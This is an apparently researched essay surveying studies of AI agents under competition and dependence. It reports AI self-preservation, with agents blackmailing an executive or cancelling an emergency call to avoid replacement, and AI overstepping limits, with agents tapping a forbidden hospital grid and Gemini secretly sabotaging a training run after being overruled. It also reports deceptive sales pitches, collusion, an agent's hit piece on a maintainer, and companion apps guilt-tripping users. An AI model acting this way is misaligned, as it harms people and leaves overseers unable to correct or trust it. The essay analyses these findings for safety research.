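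The headline results, which El and Zou repeated at the 2026 ICML conference on machine learning, are that sales rose by 6.3% while deceptive marketing rose by 14.0%, and that engagement on social media rose by 7.5% while disinformation rose by 188.6%. "Sales" are wins in head-to-head comparisons with the untrained model, so the trained model won 56.3% of them instead of half. The 14.0% is a relative increase, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%. The 6.3% and 14.0% figures also come from different versions of Llama, and the version that gained 6.3 points in sales became only 5.7% more deceptive.

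| Task | Model | Learned from | Wins above 50% (points) | Deceptive or false messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | Winning messages | 6.3 | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Sales | Llama | Winning messages and reasons | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales | Qwen | Winning messages | 0.1 | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Sales | Qwen | Winning messages and reasons | 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Social media | Llama | Winning messages | 2.8 | 7.78% | 6.64% |
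| Social media | Llama | Winning messages and reasons | 2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media | Qwen | Winning messages | 5.4 | 1.66% | 3.97% |
| Social media | Qwen | Winning messages and reasons | 7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% |

Disinformation rose sharply only in Qwen. Llama started with much more of it and improved, and the two models ended fairly close together. Including the elections and a measure of encouragement to unsafe behaviour, harm rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure, so the direction of the effect is fairly consistent, but its size varies.

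Some of the false claims are ones a pushy salesman might make. Before training, one pitch for a watch case didn't mention the material. After training on winning messages, the pitch mentioned "high-quality materials", and after training on the reasons as well, it described the case as silicone, which isn't in the product description. El and Zou report that such claims appeared even though the models had been told to be truthful.

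But the increase in deception probably didn't always come from learning to win sales. Qwen's pitches became more deceptive while winning almost no additional sales. The training may have made the model less careful about facts. Comparing it with a model trained on randomly chosen pitches would help separate the two explanations.

The training also doesn't isolate the effect of competition. It compared two drafts from the same model, and developers use similar comparisons to make ordinary chatbots more helpful. A model trained to please an audience one message at a time might have become just as deceptive, but El and Zou's main experiments didn't test this. Competition matters here mostly because a company that loses customers to more persuasive rivals has more reason to train its models for approval than a company with no rivals.

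The harm then falls on customers, voters and readers instead of on the rival, and whether the agent gains from it depends on whether they notice. GPT-4o-mini could not check what the watch case was made of. Real buyers can read reviews or return the product, and El and Zou acknowledge that training on real people's feedback might therefore punish false claims. They also tried to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini, but OpenAI's system rejected the election task.

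### Threats of removal and death

*The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma et al., 2025) came closer to directly comparing models with and without competition. Four leading models of the time (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4) discussed a question over several rounds. In the competitive version, the researchers told them that the discussion was a zero-sum game with one winner and that the loser "will receive no benefits and will be removed from the platform".

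A language model then scored the answers for boasting, inflammatory language, aggression and flattery. On difficult factual questions the combined score rose from 0.07 in the ordinary debates to 0.19 in the competitive ones. On open-ended research questions it rose from 0.25 to 1.15, and on persuasive essays from 0.27 to 1.18. Boasting rose the most. Accuracy on the factual questions also fell from 0.24 to 0.20, and the factuality score of the essays fell from 0.50 to 0.26.

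The effect is probably larger on open-ended tasks because boasting might sway an evaluator when there is no right answer, whereas it can't make a wrong answer right. A neutral judge who commented on the quality of the proposals after each round lowered the score for the essays from 1.18 to 0.71. A judge who openly favoured some agents encouraged flattery instead. With the neutral judge, however, accuracy on the factual questions fell further, from 0.20 to 0.10. Ma and colleagues suggest that the feedback made the agents converge too early, when a hard search may need wilder guesses.

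Misbehaviour scores were somewhat lower with ten agents than with four on all three tasks. This is weak evidence for Konrad's argument that sabotage is a problem of small numbers, because the larger groups also contained different models, some much less combative. Insults in a group discussion also differ from sabotage against a single target, because they can reach every rival at once.

The experiment's main weakness is that the competitive instructions combine at least two things, a rival who can take the prize and a threat to remove the loser. An agent with no rival might behave just as badly if it faced removal for falling below a fixed standard. It might also compete politely for a prize if nobody threatened it. Testing both cases would show how much of the change comes from competition. The bad behaviour was also limited to what the agents said, since they had no means of damaging each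 other's work.

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, adapted Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple agents gather food on a grid. In their version, language-model agents used up energy every turn and died when they ran out. The agents could move, gather energy, share it, reproduce, or kill a nearby agent and take its energy.

In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no source of energy on the grid. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked.

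In a world without food, an agent that stayed still used 1 unit of energy a turn, so killing a neighbour with 20 units gave it at most about 20 more turns. This was pure competition, because every unit one agent took was a unit the other lost, and the other agent had nothing else to offer. Agents also had few things to do. Their instructions included the option to "attack and kill" others for energy, and an agent that explored found nothing.

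All the attack rates are multiples of one sixth, which suggests each model had only about six trials, so GPT-4o's 83.3% would be five attacks out of six. In a larger and less desperate simulation with up to 60 agents, only GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked anyone, and GPT-4o also shared a lot.

In both of these studies, any harm the agents did was to other AI agents. In *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025), agents could also harm humans. Four copies of the same model had to survive for 13 turns, each using 1 unit of power per turn. They could draw up to 5 units at a time from a shared battery, or take 10 from a grid that supplied hospitals and homes. They were told that the grid was forbidden and that using it harmed people.

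The agents never needed the grid to survive. When power was scarce, the battery held enough to keep all four alive if each drew 2.5 units. In the two easier conditions, they started with enough to survive without drawing anything. Some models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, almost never used the grid. Copies of Qwen 2.5 72B used it 31.3 times per run when power was scarce, in about 60% of all the agents' turns, and 19.7 times when power was plentiful. Scarcity made this model behave considerably worse, but most of the harm would have happened without it.

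Mohammadi and Yavari ran 570 simulations with 11 models. Five of the models changed their use of the grid significantly depending on how much power was available, while the other six behaved much the same throughout, whether well or badly. All of the models were already fairly old or small when the study came out, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems.

As in the stag hunts, mistrust may have caused some of the harm. Agents powered by the worst-behaved models emptied the shared battery within two turns and then tapped the grid. An agent that expects the others to empty the battery has a reason to tap the grid that it wouldn't have if they took equal shares. Agents powered by the well-behaved models left the hospitals alone, but they shared almost no power with each other, and their survival rates fell below 50%.

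### When rivals cooperate

Competing language models sometimes cooperate. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), agents running on Google's Gemini Pro often did so when they played each other over several rounds. One of the games resembles the contest for a contract in the theory of sabotage, except that the agents cannot sabotage each other. Two agents bid for a resource worth 2 to each of them, such as capacity on a network. Each pays its bid and receives a share of the resource in proportion to that bid.

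If each agent considers only its own payoff, both bid 0.5. Each gets a half share of the resource, worth 1, and keeps 0.5 after subtracting its bid. If both bid 0.1 instead, each still gets half but keeps 0.9. When Yao and colleagues told the agents to maximise their profit in the current round and ignore the future, they settled on the selfish equilibrium. With ten rounds and some advice about cooperating, the agents gradually lowered their bids and came close to the best joint outcome.

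In one run, the first agent cut its bid to 0.1 and the second to 0.2. The first agent received a third of the resource and kept 0.57, which was less than the second agent's 1.13 but more than the 0.5 it had made before. It left its bid at 0.1, reasoning that the second agent would probably match that bid after seeing it.

However, Yao and colleagues gave the agents quite specific advice. They told them that everyone would profit if they all lowered their bids by the same factor, and that they should signal their intentions with a low bid, match low bids and punish exploitation. In a Cournot game, where each agent's quantity affects the price they all face, they told the agents only to maximise their total profit over several rounds. The agents then changed their quantities slowly, and the result depended on where they started. The study shows that Gemini Pro can follow a cooperative strategy,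 but it's weaker evidence that the model would come up with one.

Yao and colleagues described the agents' behaviour with a formula in which each agent gives some weight to the others' payoffs, much like the stake in Stewart and colleagues' account of conflict. This weight fell almost to zero after an opponent broke the cooperative pattern, and it shrank as the last round approached. It was also low when agents could see only the total of all bids or quantities, probably because they couldn't tell who was cooperating. Cobben and colleagues' scenarios give the players only one move, so they leave out any cooperation that comes from expecting to meet again.

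The agents' cooperation reduced the network operator's revenue. The operator received 1 when both agents bid 0.5, but only 0.2 when both bid 0.1. The agents' combined gain of 0.8 came entirely from the operator's lost revenue, so their cooperation was also collusion.

Cobben and colleagues tried to produce cooperation by adding an institution to each scenario. They tested six models with five kinds of arrangement:

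- The two sides exchange messages that bind nobody.
- They sign a binding contract.
- They sign a contract with penalties for breaking it.
- They agree on payments that depend on what each side does.
- A trusted mediator privately recommends an action to each side.

Without any of these, the six models reached the best joint outcome 62% of the time. The mediator raised this to 93%, while simple contracts added only 3 percentage points.

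A mediator helps most where the problem is trust or coordination, since each side can expect the other to receive a matching recommendation. But the institutions existed only as text added to the scenario, whereas two real governments would first have to agree on a mediator they both trust. A language model may also follow a trusted party's recommendation simply because it tends to follow instructions.

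Messages and contracts also backfired in Chicken. Both sides stood firm and crashed in 6% of cases without either, 26% with messages and 38% with contracts. The models often stood firm after learning that the other side would give way. An assurance of cooperation can prevent conflict in a stag hunt, where the best reply is to cooperate, but it can provoke conflict in Chicken, where the best reply is aggression.

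### How much is role-play?

A language model learns from a large amount of human writing, including war stories and game theory textbooks. When researchers place it in a simulated world where food is scarce and there is one other survivor, it may do what a character in such a story would do. That is different from having a lasting drive to win or survive, and in several of the experiments the character it plays changes easily.

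When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories from their 490 prisoner's dilemmas and left only the payoffs, the models chose the selfish equilibrium 91% of the time on average. With the stories, both sides had cooperated in 47% of cases. Adding numbers to the stories in the prisoner's dilemmas and games of Chicken also made most models more selfish, though it barely affected Claude 4.5 Sonnet and a few others. In the coordination games, shuffling the options lowered the models' success by 10.5 points, because some models tended to pick whichever option came first.

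Masumori and Ikegami added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" to the models' instructions. GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83.3% to 16.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking, while Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked as often as before. Masumori and Ikegami infer that GPT-4o's aggression without the sentence reflected a genuine survival instinct. But the result fits role-play at least as well, since such an instinct should not depend so heavily on one sentence that leaves the rules unchanged. GPT-4o's fall may also be partly luck, because each condition had only about six trials. If the sentence had no effect, a gap at least that large in either direction would still occur about 8% of the time.

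Mohammadi and Yavari changed their agents' behaviour by telling them how they felt. After an agent used the forbidden grid, its next instructions described strong guilt, and after it helped another agent, the instructions described satisfaction. Under scarcity, this cut Qwen 2.5 72B's use of the grid from 31.3 times per run to 6.9. Explaining the same feelings to the agents in advance reduced use only to 20.8, and some agents planned to take the power first and make amends later. The amount of harm the same model did therefore depended heavily on what its instructions said and when it read them.

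Cobben and colleagues also used a language model to search the written reasoning of ten models for signs that they suspected a test and changed their behaviour to pass it. It found such signs in only 0.34% of samples. This makes it less likely that the models were deliberately behaving well to pass a test, but it doesn't rule out role-play, because a model can treat a scenario as fiction without saying so in its reasoning.

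But the models were responding to the situation as well as to the wording. In Mohammadi and Yavari's simulation, the warning about hospitals stayed the same while the amount of power changed, and Qwen 2.5 72B still used the grid almost 60% more when power was scarce. GPT-5.1 wrote the Chicken scenarios and the prisoner's dilemmas in much the same style, yet most models were far more cooperative in Chicken, where mutual aggression is disastrous for both sides.

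Role-play explains less in El and Zou's experiment than in the others, because the training changed the model itself. The model's false claims about products would also mislead a buyer whatever caused them. Likewise, an agent that plays a ruthless competitor can do real harm if it has access to real accounts. A company might sincerely tell its sales agent that it will be replaced if a rival outsells it. If the agent then lies to customers, that warning may be much of the cause, and the company could remove it while still competing.

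## Does an AI agent that needs a person have reason to spare that person, or to coerce them?

An agent that needs a person's approval loses if that person disappears, whereas a competitor of that person usually gains. But the more the agent needs the approval, the more it would also gain by forcing the person to give it.

### When a threat pays

Suppose an agent gains 10 units of value if a human approves its request, and the human has refused. Removing the human gains the agent nothing, because nobody is left to approve the request. But if the agent can make a threat that uses 1 unit and has a 30% chance of changing the human's mind, it gains 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2 units on average. The agent therefore has an incentive to coerce the human, even though it has no incentive to remove them.

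If the agent has an alternative worth 7, such as a different project, it gets 7 even if the human holds out. Its dependence on the human, the amount the approval adds, is then only 3. The same threat now yields 0.3 × (10 − 7) − 1 = −0.1, so making it leaves the agent slightly worse off. In general, a threat benefits the agent when the threat's chance of success multiplied by the agent's dependence is greater than what the agent loses by making it. Here the agent's dependence must be above about 3.3, so its alternative must be worth less than about 6.7.

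The alternative also weakens the agent's reason to protect the human. Suppose the human is willing to approve but is in danger, and the agent would lose 5 by preventing the harm. Without an alternative, the agent would lose 10 if it let the harm happen, so it is better off helping. With the alternative, it would lose only 3, so it is better off not helping. The motives to protect and to coerce both grow with the agent's dependence, which by Emerson's rule is also the human's power over the agent. Whether a very dependent agent has reason to protect or threaten a person therefore depends largely on whether that person cooperates.

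A good harmless option can remove the agent's incentive to threaten even if its dependence on the person stays the same. Suppose an honest argument works one time in five and takes nothing from the agent's payoff. If the agent has time for only one attempt, arguing yields 2, the same as threatening, so it has no reason to prefer the threat. If it has time for both, it still has reason to threaten once the argument has failed. Reducing the downside of a threat has the opposite effect. If making the threat takes 0.1 from the agent's payoff instead of 1, threatening yields 0.8 even for the agent with an alternative worth 7.

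The agent may also need the human again. Suppose the human would approve later requests worth 4 in total, but never deals again with an agent that has threatened them. For the agent without an alternative, the threat then yields 2 − 4 = −2, so it does better to accept the refusal. If it expects the human to stop dealing with it anyway, it has no later approvals to lose, and the threat yields 2 again.

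### States that expect to be cut off

Political scientists have long argued about a similar problem between states. Liberal theorists hold that trade promotes peace because war would destroy that trade. Realists reply that a state that relies on foreign oil or markets is vulnerable and may try to seize them. *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict* (Snyder, 2015) reports considerable evidence for both claims.

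Copeland (2015), in *Economic Interdependence and War*, tried to reconcile them with his trade-expectations theory. It holds that dependence restrains a state that expects trade to continue, but gives a state that expects to be cut off a reason to fight before its economy weakens. Japan, for example, attacked the United States in December 1941, a few months after an American embargo had cut off most of its oil.

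Suppose a state with no metal of its own could seize a mining region, which would be worth 20 to it after the costs of the war. Buying the metal from its neighbour is worth 5 a year. If the state expects ten more years of trade, peace is worth 50 and war would be a mistake. If it expects an embargo in two years, peace is worth only 10 and war is worth more. Current trade is the same in both cases. A state with its own mines would lose little from the embargo and would have much less reason to fight.

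Copeland supports the theory with detailed histories of great-power conflicts, from the Napoleonic Wars to the Cold War. Gartzke (2017), in *Theoretical and Methodological Reflections on Economic Interdependence and War*, objects that a researcher who looks mainly at rivals and wars can't learn much about why other states stay at peace. Trade may prevent war mainly by keeping states from becoming rivals.

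Cause and effect may also run the other way, because states trade less with countries they expect to fight. For example, the United States worked hard to keep Western merchants from trading with the Soviet Union. A state may therefore expect an embargo because relations are already hostile, in which case the embargo didn't make war likely. Trade may also be too small to matter. Gartzke found that since the Second World War, fewer than 4% of pairs of states have traded enough for losing that trade to add much to the losses from a serious conflict.

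Two further objections concern the theory itself. If both states can see that trade will make one of them relatively stronger, that state's good expectations can alarm the other. If they can't see the future, what they do depends on what their leaders happen to believe, and Gartzke complains that Copeland says too little about where those beliefs come from. In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) similarly complain that the theory doesn't trace expectations to objective features of the international system.

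The reasoning is therefore better supported than the claim that it explains many wars. Researchers can avoid one of these problems with AI agents, because they can tell an agent what to expect and see how its behaviour changes.

### Blackmail at a fictional company

The best-known experiments of this kind are in Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025), which tested 16 models from several developers. Each model played "Alex", an agent that read a fictional company's emails and could send its own without approval. The emails showed that an executive, Kyle, was going to replace the agent that afternoon and that he was having an affair.

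In the main version, the agent had instructions to promote American interests, while the company was moving towards a more global outlook that the new model would share. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96 of 100 runs, although nobody had told it to.

The researchers then separated the two possible motives. In one version, the agent still faced replacement but had no particular goal, and the emails described the new model as a better performer with the same priorities. In another, the agent's goal conflicted with the company's, but the agent was guaranteed to stay on. Here the possible harm was leaking confidential blueprints to a supposed competitor that shared the agent's goal. The table shows the results for seven of the models, with 100 runs for each figure.

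| Model | Blackmail, with replacement and goal conflict | Blackmail, with replacement only | Leaking, with goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

When the models faced neither replacement nor a conflict, none of them blackmailed anyone, and there was only one leak, by Llama 4 Maverick. So having compromising information wasn't enough to make the models use it.

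The agent needed Kyle because he had the authority to call off its replacement. The emails implied that his likely successors agreed with him, so getting rid of him would have achieved little. In a more extreme version, he was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the agent could cancel the call to emergency services. In this version, his death would prevent the replacement. Claude Opus 4 cancelled the call in 65% of runs and DeepSeek-R1 in 94%.

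The models therefore threatened Kyle when they needed a decision from him and let him die when they only needed him gone. This is consistent with the idea that an agent's need for a person affects how it harms them. But each scenario was built around one method, so the models didn't choose between the two. Anthropic also calls the server-room scenario extremely contrived.

The main objection to all these experiments is that the agents had few other options. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind and that the chief executive and the board were out of reach. In the earlier example's terms, the researchers had reduced the value of honest argument almost to zero. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment* quotes lead researcher Aengus Lynch as saying he went through hundreds of prompts to trigger blackmail in Claude.

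Anthropic acknowledges this, and says that putting the affair and the shutdown close together may have nudged the models into using the affair to prevent the shutdown. The 96% rate is therefore weak evidence of how often an agent would blackmail someone in an ordinary office, and the researchers knew of no real case at the time. The differences between the versions are more informative, because most of the artificial features were present in all of them.

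The models may also have been role-playing. When asked to decide first whether it was in a test, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it said it was a test. If these stated beliefs affected its behaviour, a more convincing scenario might have produced more blackmail. But a model's written reasoning isn't a reliable guide to what caused its behaviour.

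### Is replacement like an embargo?

An agent that expects its operator to replace it is like a state that expects an embargo, because neither has anything more to gain from good behaviour. The blackmail results partly fit this comparison, but the reasons vary by model.

GPT-4.1 behaved much as an agent with a goal would. It blackmailed Kyle in 80% of runs when the new model would undo its work, and never when the new model had the same priorities. An agent that only wants a job done has no reason to resist a successor that will do it better. But Claude Opus 4 resisted such a successor in 86% of runs, so the loss of its goal can't explain most of its behaviour. In their written reasoning, models facing a successor with the same priorities sometimes distrusted the description of the new system, argued that their own shutdown must be bad for the company, or asserted that self-preservation was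 critical. Anthropic suspects that several of these causes contributed.

The prospect of future trade restrains a state only if an attack would end the trade. The agents leaked even though they expected to stay on, which seems to count against the comparison with states, but an agent whose position is guaranteed whatever it does has nothing to lose by leaking. A fairer test, which these experiments didn't include, would promise the agent a long future with the company only if it behaves. For now, the evidence that expecting replacement can provoke an agent is better than the evidence that expecting to continue restrains it.

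A state that loses its trade also carries on, poorer and weaker, and fights to avoid that future. An agent that has been replaced does not carry on, so it loses something only if its goals concern what happens afterwards or if it values its own continuation. An agent whose task is to sort today's mail loses nothing if a new model takes over tomorrow. This is another reason to prefer limited tasks to open-ended missions, besides the resources they consume.

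Factors that have little to do with dependence can also change how a model responds to a shutdown. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang gave four models decisions about shutting a system down. When the decision concerned the model itself, GPT-4o acted to preserve itself 1% of the time when no other models were involved and 43% of the time when they were. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rate rose from 2% to 83%. The theory of trade expectations does not obviously explain these increases.

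The comparison suggests a precaution. A state planning an embargo can't disarm the other side first, but a company can revoke an agent's email access before announcing that the agent will be replaced. This removes the agent's leverage, though it may still have the same motive.

### What later models do

A company can also retrain an agent. Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the original scenarios, according to heise online's *Anthropic finds answer* (2026). The company blames the earlier behaviour on internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on preserving itself.

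A model that scores perfectly on a well-known test may still misbehave in other situations. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) reports that training Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial dilemmas similar to those in the test cut its blackmail rate almost to zero. But the model still misbehaved in very different situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. Anthropic achieved the same improvement on the test with about 1/28 as much training data by using examples in which the model gives advice on difficult situations instead of facing the dilemma itself. It expects this training to carry over better because the examples are less like the test.

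Researchers still find new failures when they look for them. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in new simulations. In one simulation, the agent objected to a training experiment and the project lead overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro then tampered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, and in 11 of them it hid what it had done. In one run it replaced the contents of a crucial file with zeros, so the training appeared to succeed but had no effect.

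Kimi K2.6 made one hidden change in 20 runs, and the other ten models made none in 200, although most of them sometimes intervened openly without permission. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking the models by these rates because they adjusted the scenario while testing it on some of the models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Gemini could edit the files itself even while the project lead kept refusing, so it had no need to threaten her. Giving an agent broad access can therefore reduce its incentive to coerce people but make it easier for the agent to ignore them.

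### The matplotlib incident

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun attacked Scott Shambaugh after he rejected its code change. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts with about 130 million downloads a month. He rejected the change because the project requires the involvement of a human who understands the change, and because it had reserved this task for beginners.

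Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, noted that the agent replied with a link to a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. According to Shambaugh (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent had searched his past contributions and the internet for material, claimed that he felt threatened by AI, and presented invented details as fact. It later apologised and kept submitting code to other projects.

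Shambaugh believes the agent was trying to shame him into accepting its code, and Lynch and colleagues also describe the post as attempted coercion. But a blackmailer normally threatens harm before carrying it out, so that the victim can gain something by giving in. This agent had already published its post, which fits revenge, or an appeal to readers to pressure him, about as well as it fits a threat.

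The agent also had little to gain. Its job was to fix bugs in scientific software, and there were plenty of other projects. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth including, so they wouldn't have accepted anyone's code for it. But the post took almost no effort to write, and about a quarter of the comments that Shambaugh saw online supported the agent. When an attack takes so little effort, even a very small chance of success can make it worthwhile.

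It is unclear how much a human was involved. The agent's operator came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. The operator claimed to have given the agent little guidance, usually in replies of five to ten words such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator also denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it went up. Nobody has been able to verify these claims, and the operator left the agent running for six days after the attack.

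The operator also released the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down", but also an instruction not to be an asshole. The agent could edit this file, and the operator didn't know when the line about not standing down was added.

The agent's activity log shows that it published the post 8 hours into a 59-hour stretch of work that continued day and night. Shambaugh takes this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. The log shows that software was doing the work, but the operator could still have sent the agent a message during that time.

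Shambaugh eventually put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the post without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an AI. Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* (2026) found some of the coverage too credulous. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute also reported a case in which an agent pressured an open-source maintainer.

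If the operator ordered the post, the incident shows a person using an agent to harass somebody anonymously and with little effort. If not, a few lines telling the agent to stand its ground may have been enough to produce the attack. Shambaugh wants rules that would let people trace an agent to its operator and hold the operator liable. Such rules would discourage attacks in both cases, since an operator who expects to be held liable for what an agent publishes has a reason to read it first.

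## What incentives arise when people depend on AI systems?

When an agent needs a person's approval, the person has power over the agent. But millions of people now rely on AI systems for company, advice or help with their work. By Emerson's rule, their dependence gives whoever controls the system, usually a company, power over them.

### How a company gains from dependence

Suppose two companion apps, whose chatbots act as a friend or partner, each charge 10 a month and are worth 30 a month to a new user. She gains 20 from either, so she doesn't depend on either. After a year with one of them, its memory of her life makes it worth 45 to her, while the other is still worth 30. At the old price she would lose 15 by switching, so the app's owner could raise the price to almost 25 and she would still do better to stay. The owner could instead take that 15 by showing her more advertisements,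 weakening her privacy, or steering her towards products that earn it a commission.

So far the owner has gained power by making the app more useful, but it can also gain power by making the app harder to leave. If leaving would make her feel so guilty that it was as bad as losing another 5 a month, the owner could raise the price to almost 30, even though the guilt makes her more dependent without benefiting her. She would then keep only about 15 a month, less than the 20 she would have had with the other app from the start.

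Companies that expect to profit from attached users may compete for new ones by offering cheap first months, which would give those users some of this gain in advance. These discounts don't help people who are already attached.

### Whose incentive is it?

The most obvious incentive is the company's incentive to keep people using its product. Companion apps make money from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases, and *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) points out that revenue from all three grows when users stay longer.

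A trained model may have no incentive to make users depend on it and still behave as if it did. Suppose a developer trains a model to get users to send more messages. When a user says goodbye, the model sometimes wishes them a good day and sometimes hints at a secret. If the hints bring more messages, training makes them more likely, even though the model may have no goal that concerns the user.

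*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) lists training for engagement among the likely causes of possessive behaviour, and notes that the developers of XiaoIce, a popular chatbot, explicitly optimised it for engagement. The paper also suggests that a model may simply imitate the jealous lovers in its training data. If a chatbot is possessive because of a line in its instructions, the company can delete that line, but if the behaviour came from training, it may have to retrain the model.

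Third parties can also profit from a user's dependence. An advertiser or a government might pay or pressure a company to influence people who trust its chatbot. Knox and colleagues cite instructions that restricted what xAI's Grok said about Elon Musk, the company's owner, and Donald Trump. They also imagine, drawing partly on a story by Ted Chiang, a criminal who copies a user's AI companion and threatens to torture the copy unless the user pays. The threat could work even if the copy felt nothing, because it relies on the user's attachment.

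### What happens when users say goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues tested how six popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. A language model played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a goodbye and two of them judged the app's reply. They collected 200 replies from each app. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies used emotional manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, used none. It focuses on mental health and operates as a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose.

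The contrast with Flourish fits the idea that a company's incentives shape its chatbot, but Flourish is only one app and differs from the others in several ways. Business model predicts little among the other five apps. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all showed ads, yet PolyBuzz had the highest rate of the five and Chai the lowest. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether training, developers' instructions or something else produces the replies.

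In an experiment testing whether such replies work, 1,161 people chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Each received one of six replies and could leave or continue. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with one of these replies (the neutral one was slightly different) and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving (seconds) | Average further messages | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
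|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving early | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

The hint kept people about six times as long as the neutral reply, and it didn't make readers more inclined to abandon the app. A company that follows its incentives would therefore choose the tactic that users are least likely to resent. In a third experiment, people who received the hint were more curious than those who received a neutral reply, but they expected no more enjoyment from continuing, so greater enjoyment doesn't explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply and found that about three quarters of the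 users had repeated that they were leaving. Many users were polite, even when the chatbot had pretended to restrain them.

These participants had talked to the chatbot for at most 15 minutes, so they can hardly have depended on it. The hint worked as well after 5 minutes of conversation as after 15. The experiments show that a chatbot can delay a user's exit by appealing to curiosity and good manners, but they are weak evidence of what it could do to someone who has talked to it every night for a year. The average delay was less than a minute and a half. In three sets of chat logs, users said goodbye in only 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations.

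### Relationships without a good ending

Knox and colleagues describe 18 traits that might make AI companions harmful. Their analysis is openly speculative, and some of its examples come from science fiction, but there are real examples of several traits.

A relationship with a chatbot has no natural end. The chatbot stays available for as long as the company runs it, while a human friend may move away or make new friends. The user therefore has to end the relationship, which some find painful. One Replika user wrote on Reddit that they feared their companion would be left alone, or erased, if they stopped talking to it. A company that charges a subscription has little reason to relieve that fear.

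The company can also harm users by ending the relationship, which it can do at any time. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from its main interface, and some users mourned it. Users of a companion app called Soulmate reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping when it shut down. The company gains nothing from its users' grief in such cases, but it saves money by neglecting to provide a gentler ending.

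Knox and colleagues count users as harmed if they are worse off than they would be without the AI companion or with a more responsibly designed one. By the second standard, an app can harm a lonely person by making them feel guilty whenever they log off, even if they are still better off than they would be without it.

Attachment may also lead people to protect a system they ought to switch off. Knox and colleagues call this the empathic shutdown problem. In a 2018 experiment, people were more likely to leave a small robot on if it had fearfully objected to being turned off. An AI system with a goal of staying on could exploit this sympathy, which could also benefit systems without that goal.

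### Telling reliance from overreliance

Many people confide in a chatbot without being harmed. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) reserve the term "emotional overreliance" for reliance that becomes increasingly intense or compulsive, excludes other people, or reduces a person's autonomy. They list 14 behaviours that may indicate it, such as letting the chatbot judge whether one's feelings are justified. They separately list 35 harms, including loneliness, loss of autonomy and damage to other relationships. Keeping the lists separate lets researchers check whether the behaviours and harms occur together.

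They applied both lists to 114 chat histories that 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika donated, after removing those that were purely role-play. At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the histories, and at least one of the harms in 10.5%.

The first figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the most widespread behaviour was treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, which is what these apps are for. This appeared in 58 of the 72 histories that showed any such behaviour. Clear signs that the chatbot was replacing people were rare. In five histories, users indicated that they had no need to talk to others, and only one history showed a compulsive return to the app. The behaviours were also concentrated in a few histories, with five containing 61% of the messages that showed any of them.

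The harms vary in seriousness, and the chatbot may not have caused all of them. One man was distressed when Replika asked for his name just after he had told it about his wife's affair. Another user was sad to be confiding in an AI because they seemed to have nobody else to turn to, but that loneliness may have been why they used the app. Some of the overlap between behaviours and harms also comes from how they are categorised, because emotional dependence is listed as a behaviour and dependency as a harm.

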